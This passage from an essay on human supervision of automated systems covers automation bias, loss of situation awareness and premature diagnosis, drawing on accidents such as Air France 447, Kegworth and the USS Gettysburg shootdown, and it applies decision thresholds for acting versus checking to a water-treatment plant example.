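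People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had left everything to the software were affected more than those who had kept some control. Participants generally perceived the information on the screen, but under automation they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants had most likely shifted from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare it with the alternatives, but someone who watches software choose can see the same facts without connecting them.

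Approving or vetoing decisions therefore seems to preserve some understanding, though less than making them. An experiment with pilots supports the idea that even a small role helps. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared automation that handled a targeting task completely with automation that found the target and left the pilot to release the weapon. In both conditions, the pilots also had to monitor another part of the display by hand, and they responded faster on that task when they kept the decision to release the weapon. This result concerns attention while the automation was working, and does not show how well the pilots would have recovered from a failure.

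The effect of automation also depends on which part of the work it takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked with various combinations of human and computer control, and the automation sometimes failed. They performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but having no part in that step made it harder to recover when the computer failed. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, so handing over a task does not always reduce a person's understanding.

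*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few researchers had systematically compared different degrees of automation, and that their results were "somewhat mixed". In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system worked, but they had lower situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

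Problems were most likely when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. At the water plant, software might display "both chlorine readings and the pump pressure are falling" or "close the valve". The second message is quicker to follow, but a supervisor who gets used to following it has less reason to look at the readings. If a dirty sensor later causes the software to recommend closing the valve, that supervisor is less prepared to disagree.

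Richard and colleagues expect people who supervise AI agents to lose understanding in a similar way, because the agents' workings are hard to see and the agents delegate tasks to one another. The researchers did not assess how serious this problem is.

### Whether trained crews show the same effect

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in a 2020 paper on nuclear control rooms. They tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator and did not find that more automation brought the predicted mix of benefits and drawbacks. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Unlike volunteers who have just learned a computer task, licensed operators already know how a reactor works and can share the work of keeping track of it with a crew.

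Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. A proper test compares how people perform when the automation fails with how they perform when it works. If more automation does not improve routine performance, the experiment cannot show whether such an improvement makes recovery from failures worse. Researchers can also recruit far fewer reactor crews than students, and crews differ from one another, so an experiment with crews can easily miss a real but moderate effect.

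The disagreement is therefore partly about which evidence is more relevant. The laboratory experiments had clearer failures and more control, while the nuclear study had the right people and a realistic setting. The laboratory evidence is strong enough that a designer should expect some disadvantage from heavy automation unless tests with trained supervisors show otherwise, but not strong enough to predict how large that disadvantage will be in a particular control room.

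To decide how much to automate, a designer also needs to know what share of faults the software will correct, not only how much worse supervisors will become at handling the rest. Suppose again that the water plant has nine dosing faults a year and its supervisors respond late to one in seven, or about 1.3 a year. New software corrects most faults, but the supervisors lose touch with the process and respond late to half of those that remain. If the software corrects eight of the nine faults, the plant has one late response every two years, a clear improvement. The plant becomes less safe only if the software corrects fewer than about 71% of faults.

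### Explaining the automation

Many designers hope to keep the benefits of automation without the loss of understanding by making the system more transparent, which means telling people what it is doing and why. They might show the data behind a recommendation, explain the software's rules, or display a confidence estimate.

Reviews of the research mostly favour transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises two that found it generally helpful, along with a 2023 meta-analysis by Robert Sargent and colleagues. In the meta-analysis, transparency improved accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and also made people depend more on the automation. The paper describes the gain in accuracy as large in one passage and as small to medium in another, so its size is uncertain.

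Their own experiments were less encouraging. They had students steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with a decision aid that recommended turning left or right. Students had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, and in an earlier experiment they often rejected advice to turn left. In the first new experiment, with 72 students, the aid took the rule into account and the instructions explained this. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% before.

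The explanation may have caused the increase, but the evidence is weak. The paper compares separate experiments, and the aid's calculations had changed along with the instructions. Elsewhere, the paper gives the earlier rate of following advice to turn left as 63%, perhaps for a different set of trials, and the later rate is no higher than that. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the ships passed at a safer distance.

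The students could hardly tell good advice from bad. They followed 72% of correct recommendations to turn and 68% of wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept an aid's advice does not by itself make them better at noticing its mistakes.

### Why a confidence figure did not help

In the second experiment, about 28 of the 56 students also saw a confidence figure for each of the aid's recommendations. Both this figure and the aid's accuracy were lower on harder problems.

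| Problem | Confidence displayed | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The figure made no significant difference. Students who saw it followed 76% of correct recommendations and 61% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for students who did not. Both groups already followed the aid less on hard problems, probably because they had seen it make mistakes.

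One likely reason is that the displayed figures understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. Its advice was always correct on easy problems and slightly better than a coin toss on hard ones, but the confidence figures differed by only about 10 percentage points. Students had little reason to treat 67% differently from 77%.

Even accurate figures might have made little difference, because the aid was right more often than not at every level of difficulty. A student with no better way to judge should have followed it every time. If students who rejected the advice turned the other way, both groups chose the better direction in about two thirds of cases. They would have chosen it in three quarters of cases if they had always followed the advice.

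In the ship experiments, students worked on their own computers, dealt with one other ship and had a few seconds for each decision. Experienced navigators might use the same information better, especially with more time to check it.

### When more information helps

Information about the automation is most useful when it could change what the supervisor does. At the water plant, a drop in the software's displayed confidence from 82% to 78% gives the supervisor no reason to act differently. But if the display shows that the two chlorine sensors disagree, the supervisor knows to test a sample by hand. The disagreement is also evidence they can check without trusting the software's conclusion.

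Explanations that only argue for the software's answer can make people more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where people classified reviews and answered law-school test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. If the water plant's software explained a recommendation to close the valve by pointing to a low reading, the explanation would be just as convincing if a dirty sensor had caused that reading.

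Too much detail can also make people miss an obvious error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices using a statistical model. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they were overloaded with information. But a 2024 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency could improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. Overload therefore seems to depend on what the designer adds and how people have to read it.

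A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the answers to the five questions on one screen and putting the details one click away. But a supervisor under pressure may never open the details, and the designer has to decide in advance which facts matter most. At Three Mile Island, the designers had put some of the important information on the back of the panel.

Endsley developed a test for displays in which the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks people about the situation. The water plant could run this test in a drill after giving the supervisor a minute at the panel. If most supervisors know the chlorine reading but not whether the valve has closed, the designer should change how the screen shows the valve before adding anything else.

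## Why supervisors act too soon on a wrong picture

A supervisor with an accurate display and plenty of time can still respond hastily. Suppose one of two chlorine sensors at the water plant is dirty and reads low. The supervisor closes the valve within a minute, although the other sensor reads normal. The alarm may have startled them. They may have thought of a failing pump first and looked no further, or seen the normal reading and explained it away. They may have followed a message telling them to close the valve, or felt that doing something was safer than waiting. The cause matters to the designer because practice at handling shocks will not help a supervisor who is calmly following a wrong instruction.

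### Startle and surprise

Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they now perceive, and it can develop slowly and quietly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that startle causes acute stress, which can disturb both thinking and control of movement. Surprise forces a person to find a new explanation before they can choose the right action, and stress makes that harder.

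Experimenters put 20 airline pilots in a moving flight simulator to measure the effect of surprise. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once after a warning and once without, and half of them had the surprise stall first. For the surprise stall, the experimenters had told the pilots to expect a harmless illusion of tilting, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale low down beside the throttles. At that moment, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds.

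The experimenters scored four parts of the recovery, including whether the pilot began by pushing the nose down and pushed far enough to avoid further stall warnings. Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it in the same session. The sickness scale also distracted them, so surprise may not account for the whole difference. But airline pilots who meet a real stall have rarely practised the recovery minutes earlier, so the effect could be larger in service.

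Surprise can make a response slower as well as worse. Landman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots took longer to respond to events they did not expect. Chen (2026) lists narrowed attention and hasty decisions among the problems crews have in unusual events, and suggests that startle and surprise may make these problems worse.

Startle appears in a log as a large or abrupt action within seconds of the event, before the supervisor has looked at any reading. A correction in the opposite direction often follows. A supervisor who is surprised but not startled is more likely to pause, or to do something that would have suited the situation they expected.

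### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took control.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot responded with large sideways movements of the stick and also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

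The BEA attributed the excessive first inputs to startle, made worse by a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude fall by about 300 feet, so the pilot may have begun by trying to regain height, and the crew had already been talking about climbing out of the cloud. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept and came back when he lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off.

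The crew had enough information to fly safely. Within about 10 seconds, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the airspeeds. The displays still showed how steeply the nose was pointing up, and the altimeter soon showed a rapid climb. If the crew had kept the usual nose angle and engine power, the aircraft would have kept flying while they worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Only later analysis showed that the first loss of altitude they saw was a false reading and that the airspeed readings would return within about a minute.

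Someone had to steady the wings at once, but nothing required the co-pilots to climb or descend. They therefore had time to check, as long as one of them held the aircraft level. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings, and none of those crews lost control.

### Settling on the first explanation

Experienced people often recognise a fault without working through the alternatives, and for common faults this is fast and usually right. If dirty sensors cause nine out of ten low chlorine readings, a supervisor who always blames the sensor will be right 90% of the time. The danger is acting on the guess without looking for evidence against it. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* argues that quick recognition also works better with some kinds of evidence than others. An experienced pilot can see when to descend by looking out of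 the window, but interpreting the numbers and modes on a digital display requires more analysis.

In 1998, industry associations in the United States and Europe published *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response*, a study of accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew handled it wrongly. A 1994 crash near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina had prompted the study. The captain of a commuter aircraft saw an engine light come on, wrongly concluded that the engine had failed, and lost control of the aircraft, which could still fly.

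The study found that the rate of such accidents per flight had barely changed for many years, even though engines had become much more reliable. A larger share of malfunctions was therefore ending in an accident, which suggests that crews had become more likely to mishandle them. A likely reason is that many pilots now complete a career without a real engine failure, and the simulators of the time did not reproduce the noise and shaking of one. A typical mistake was to abandon a take-off after a loud bang from an engine, when the aircraft was already too fast to stop on the runway but could have taken off safely on the remaining power.

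The study included only events that had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often crews acted just as fast and were right. It is better evidence that crews had not been getting enough practice as such events became rarer, much as Bainbridge predicted for process plants.

### Kegworth

The best-known accident of this kind happened on 8 January 1989, when a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet. Part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and smoke and a burning smell reached the cockpit. A 1990 report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructs what the two pilots did next.

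The captain switched off the autopilot and looked at the engine instruments, but got no clear indication. He believed the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and his knowledge of the air conditioning led him to suspect the right engine. When he asked the first officer which engine was in trouble, the first officer began to say the left, then said the right. About 20 seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine. The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments.

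The shuddering stopped almost at once, and the smoke seemed to clear. The pilots shut down the undamaged right engine about two minutes after the blade broke, and turned towards East Midlands Airport. The left engine kept running at reduced power during the descent, but failed when they increased power for the landing. They could not restart the right engine in time, and the aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

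To throttle back the right engine, the pilots switched off the autothrottle, which had been feeding extra fuel to the damaged left engine to restore its speed. Without the extra fuel, the left engine settled down and the vibration eased. The pilots saw the trouble end as they reduced power on the right, and the AAIB concluded that this persuaded them they had found the faulty engine.

A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose the supervisor at the water plant thinks a failing pump and a dirty sensor are equally likely. They restart the pump, and the chlorine reading recovers. If a restart fixes a failing pump 80% of the time, and a dirty sensor clears on its own 40% of the time, the recovery raises the probability of a pump fault only from 50% to 67%, though the supervisor may feel certain. At Kegworth, the vibration would have eased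 whichever engine was damaged, so the change gave the pilots almost no evidence about which one it was.

Other evidence could have shown the pilots their mistake. The left engine's vibration gauge went to its maximum and stayed high for some minutes. But the gauge was small, vibration gauges on older aircraft had a reputation for being unreliable, and neither pilot had much experience with the new instrument panel. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots, even after the captain announced to the passengers that the trouble was on the right. A few minutes into the descent, the captain began to review what had happened, but a radio call interrupted him and he did not finish.

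In hindsight, it is easy to pick out the vibration gauge as the decisive clue among dozens of dials, and to know why the shuddering stopped. The pilots could not have been expected to work out the autothrottle's effect in the air, but they could have compared the two engines' instruments before touching either throttle. They had time, because the aircraft was high, both engines were still producing thrust, and there was no fire warning until the last minute of the flight. The AAIB found that they had reacted prematurely and contrary to their training.

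When a supervisor has settled on an explanation too early, the log shows an action soon after the first clue, followed by few or no checks that could have proved the explanation wrong. It may also show contrary readings that stayed on the display for a long time. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed for hours that the reactor was full of water, despite contrary readings.

### An attack that was not one

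People who run large computer systems can make the same mistake. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to the account it published that day, engineers changed the permissions in a database at 11:05 UTC, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare identify automated visitors. The software that read the file crashed because it could not handle the larger version, and by about 11:20 the network was returning errors.

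Cloudflare's responders first suspected that someone was flooding the network with an enormous amount of traffic to disable it. They thought so partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, which an internal fault would not normally cause. In fact, a new version of the file went out every five minutes, and some versions were good and others bad because the database change had reached only some of the database's machines. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on separate systems. The company later called this a coincidence, but at the time it looked as if someone was attacking both.

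Until 13:05, the responders were still investigating a storage service that was failing because of the fault, and they tried measures such as limiting some accounts. By 13:37 they were working to restore an older version of the file, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

The database change was in the company's records from the start, but it stands out only in hindsight from all the other changes a large company makes in a day. The wrong first idea seems to have delayed the repair more than it caused any harmful action. Checking also took time, and websites were already failing. But the responders could have divided the work, with some going through the morning's changes while others looked for an attacker.

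### Following a false prompt

In the cases above, the wrong explanation came mostly from the people, but it can also come from the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links overreliance on AI and autonomous systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

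The classic experiment put airline pilots in a simulator on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported how they handled failures of the automation, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one of these failures, a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that an engine fire has five other indicators, but almost all of them shut the engine down in response to the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

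Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Even an honest supervisor may report checks they did not make or evidence they did not see, so an interview after an incident cannot replace the log.

Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the experimenters found this link only after the experiment, and careful people may both check more and feel more accountable.

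How an aid presents its advice also seems to matter. In a separate simulator study that Aviation Today summarises, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

### Whether people overlook the evidence or dismiss it

A pilot who follows a false message may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the message more. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five experiments with students.

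In the first, 80 students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average result for each student | With the aid | Without the aid |
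|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they thought the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but this distrust evidently did not lead them to check. Students with the aid still did better overall, because its help with ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. Before removing such an aid, a designer would need to know how serious mistakes would be in ordinary events and in those where the aid is wrong.

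A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second person, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one did not help. Students who had learned about these two errors and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

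The last three experiments used written scenarios, so the students could not overlook the gauges. In one, 70 students imagined an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a failure in the other. The experimenters stated how reliable each source was and varied the figures. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow false prompts mostly fail to look at other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it.

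If she is right, putting the contrary evidence next to the prompt should help. But students choosing on paper had no joystick and no deadline, and they had been told exactly how reliable each source was. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it had the evidence in front of them and still did not correct their expectations. Some supervisors probably overlook the gauges and others misread them, so a designer should not count on a better layout alone.

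Blindly following a prompt looks the same in a log as blindly obeying an alarm, because in both cases the supervisor acts without opening the readings. If the supervisor checked the readings but was misled, the log will show that they opened them before acting.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report that the Patriot air defence system shot down ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operating automatically under human supervision, but also made an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. They attribute these attacks to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. They still consider the automation unavoidable because threats now approach too fast for people to process the information unaided.

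### When acting feels safer than waiting

People who are unsure what is wrong may still feel they ought to do something. In 2007, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks in football and found that goalkeepers dived left or right 94% of the time. They stopped about a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre, but only about one in seven when they dived. The researchers suggested that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving. The figures suggest that goalkeepers dive too often, but they do not prove that standing still is always better, because kickers would aim away from the centre if goalkeepers stayed there more often.

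Skitka's scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor tested this preference directly. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. For half of them the computer called for the shutdown, and for the others the gauges did. The two sources were equally reliable overall, so students judging only by reliability would have shut the reactor down about half the time. Instead, they favored the shutdown whichever source recommended it. Converted into percentages, the results show shutdowns in about 68% of choices when the computer called for one and 69% when the gauges did.

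Some of what Skitka calls an action bias may have been good judgement. A needless shutdown cuts off electricity for some hours, while a missed one could release radioactivity, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. Students leaned more strongly towards shutting down when the scenario mentioned a health hazard. They also leaned that way when there was none, which is harder to justify, although an overheating reactor might still be expensive. In the car scenario, 69 students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but the preference disappeared when stopping was dangerous.

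A preference for action is therefore hard to identify from a single decision. It would show more clearly in a supervisor who keeps taking new steps before earlier ones have had time to work, or who often intervenes on disputed evidence even when waiting would do no harm.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second, fired about a minute later, narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

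The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. It found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it (quoted in Air Force Times). The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025).

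Two systems, Link 16 and IFF ("identification friend or foe"), should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16 is a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and IFF sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. But the people on watch did not know that IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

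That missing fact changes what an unanswered signal means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF gets no answer from 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, a faulty one gets no answer from half of them, and a missile never answers. If other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a contact is a missile, silence raises that chance to about 92% when the system works, but only to about 18% when it is faulty. A crew that doesn't know the system is faulty will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the contact is a missile.

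Other events that night encouraged the same mistake. The Houthis had responded to American air strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, so more missiles seemed likely. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, Air Force Times reports. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing and that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown". The crew had an explanation that fitted their expectations and lacked some of the information that might have contradicted it.

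Problems with preparation began much earlier. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. The Aviationist reports that members of the watch team did not understand the operation's timing or the plan for the aircraft's return. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

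The captain saw unknown contacts during an attack, on systems that were less reliable than his team realised. It would be unfair to judge him as if he could see two jets approaching their carrier. But the investigators judged his decision against the information available to him, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

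The crew had little time for new checks once they had identified the contacts as missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, for example, covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. But much of the wrong picture behind the final decision had formed while there was still time to correct it. There had been hours to tell the watch team that the IFF was failing and to establish which aircraft were still in the air.

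Others also responded late. A call of "stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but according to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement to order a ceasefire. The cruiser had fired both missiles by then, so an order would probably have come too late for either jet. But the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, and only chance or someone else's restraint protected it during those minutes.

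### The comparison with USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Both cruisers used the Aegis combat system, and both crews expected an air attack.

The main difference is that the Gettysburg's identification systems were faulty, whereas the Vincennes's recorded data showed the airliner in a normal, steady climb. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The Navy's investigators attributed this to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected. One operator had also reported a military identification signal, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at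 the airport the airliner had just left.

The crew could have read the aircraft's rising altitude at the time, even though they learned only later that it was an airliner. The captain was in a gun battle and had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That was enough time for someone to read the altitude aloud again from the display, but not for a thorough investigation. The investigators concluded that he had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him, a much more favorable judgment than the Gettysburg's captain received.

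The two ships would have needed different design remedies. On the Gettysburg, a clear warning that the IFF was unreliable might have made the crew less willing to rely on the lack of a response. On the Vincennes, the displayed altitude was already correct, so the display would have had to make the climb obvious to people expecting a dive.

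## Deciding whether to act now or check first

The crews at Kegworth and on the Vincennes could have checked again before they acted. But checking takes time, and in a real emergency the delay may do more harm than the mistake it prevents. A supervisor therefore needs to know how strong a suspicion must be to justify acting, and whether a check is worth the delay.

### How likely a fault has to be

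Suppose the alarm sounds at the water plant and the supervisor can't learn anything more before deciding. Closing the valve costs 50 units whether or not the doser has failed. Leaving it open costs 1,000 units if there is a fault and nothing if there isn't, so on average it costs 1,000 units times the probability of a fault. The two options cost the same when

probability of a fault = cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping prevents = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

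The supervisor should close the valve if the probability that the alarm is true is above 5%. The plant's alarm is true 8.7% of the time, so leaving the valve open leads to an average loss of 87 units, compared with 50 for closing it. If the supervisor can't learn anything more, they should close the valve even though the alarm is probably false.

If the valve closes too late in one fault out of seven, stopping prevents about 857 units of harm on average instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises to 5.8%.

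Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) write the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm) in *How do physicians decide to treat*. At the water plant, stopping for a real fault has a net benefit of 950 units and a needless stop does 50 units of harm, so this formula also gives 5%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues surveyed 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, about imaginary patients with a blood clot in the lung or leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the rule predicts. A model that combined the rule's calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone. However, they had read in the survey that they should treat above a certain probability, so the results are weak evidence that doctors follow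 such a rule unprompted.

### What a five-minute test is worth

Suppose the supervisor can test a water sample by hand. The test takes 5 minutes and is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. As before, 95 of every 1,094 alarms are for real faults. The supervisor could close the valve at every alarm, or test first and close it only if the test indicates a fault.

| Over 1,094 alarms | Close at once | Test first |
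|---|---|---|
| Stops for real faults | 95 | 95% of 95 = 90.25 |
| Needless stops | 999 | 5% of 999 = 49.95 |
| Cost of all stops, at 50 units each | 54,700 | 7,010 |
| Real faults that the test misses | 0 | 5% of 95 = 4.75 |
| Cost of missed faults, at 1,000 units each | 0 | 4,750 |
| Average cost per alarm | 50 | 10.75 |

Testing first results in a loss of 6.41 units per alarm from stops and 4.34 from missed faults, or 10.75 in total. It misses about one real fault in 20, but avoids so many needless stops that the total loss is about a fifth of that from stopping without testing.

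The figures in the table exclude any harm from the 5-minute delay. Testing saves 42,940 units over the 1,094 alarms, and each fault that the supervisor detects but stops too late because of the test would reduce that saving by 1,000. Closing the valve at once would therefore be the better choice only if the delay caused the full harm in at least 43 of the 90 faults the test detects, or about 48%.

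Testing leaves 11 minutes of the 16-minute margin for everything else. If supervisors' response times are exponentially distributed with the 8-minute average assumed earlier, about a quarter of responses would take longer than 11 minutes. With those late responses included, testing first costs about 32 units per alarm, still less than the 50 units for an immediate stop that always comes in time.

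On a night with a margin of only 6 minutes, the test leaves 1 minute for everything else. Nearly nine out of 10 responses to a detected fault would come too late, and testing first would result in a loss of about 84 units, so a supervisor who can close the valve at once should do so. On these assumptions, the test is worthwhile only if the margin is longer than about 11 minutes.

### When a check cannot change the decision

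A check has no value if the supervisor would do the same thing whatever the result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this to medicine by deriving two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the higher one, and should test only between them.

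At the water plant, these thresholds are about 0.28% and 50% if the delay is harmless and there is time for one test. The table applies them to the kinds of evidence a supervisor might have, including the graded alarms with two sensors. Costs are averages in units, and the test's errors are independent of the sensors' errors.

| Evidence | Chance of a fault | Do nothing | Close at once | Test first |
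|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average hour, before looking at any alarm | 0.1% | **1** | 50 | 2.6 |
| One of two sensors is low | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | **3** |
| The single-sensor alarm sounds | 8.7% | 87 | 50 | **10.75** |
| Both sensors are low | 90% | 900 | **50** | 88 |

Testing is a mistake when both sensors read low, because the test gives a wrong all-clear for one fault in 20, and those errors do more harm than the few needless stops it would prevent. If only one sensor reads low, testing saves just 2 units, so a supervisor with more urgent work could reasonably skip it.

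The range in which testing is worthwhile may be wider than this. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that the usual calculation treats a test as positive or negative, although many tests give a graded result. A hand test of the water, for example, gives a chlorine level. A supervisor who already strongly suspects a fault can close the valve if the level is borderline, while one who doubts there is a fault can close it only if the level is very low. Using the result this way makes the test more valuable, and Mungan shows that treating graded results as merely positive or negative leads to too little testing.

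### What the calculation leaves out

The supervisor rarely knows the probabilities. If dosing faults occurred once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, only 4.5% of alarms would be true, and a supervisor who could not test should leave the valve open. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in a plant with a few years of records. The estimate matters less when a good test is available, because testing first is best whenever the probability that an alarm is true is between 0.28% and 50%.

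Shared causes of error are a more serious problem. Suppose a blocked sampling pipe causes half of the false alarms, and the supervisor takes the test sample from the same pipe. The test then confirms all of those false alarms. A bad result raises the probability of a fault to only 15%, compared with 64% if the errors were independent. The average cost of testing first triples to about 32 units. Taking the sample from a different place avoids this at no cost.

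People under stress may also perform a test badly or misread its result. If the test's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% during a real alarm, testing first would result in a loss of about 30 units. That would still be better than closing at once, but the designer should measure accuracy in realistic drills instead of relying on the manufacturer's figure.

The harms may also depend on how likely a fault is, a case that *The threshold model revisited* treats separately. For instance, the doser may be most likely to fail on hot days, when people also drink the most water. A single threshold based on average harm would then be too high on those days.

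### Gathering evidence as time runs out

A supervisor can often make several checks, and has to decide after each one whether to make another. The mathematics for this is called sequential sampling. The decision-maker updates the probability after each piece of evidence and stops when the probability crosses an upper or lower bound. If there is a deadline, the upper bound falls as the deadline approaches, because there is less chance to learn more.

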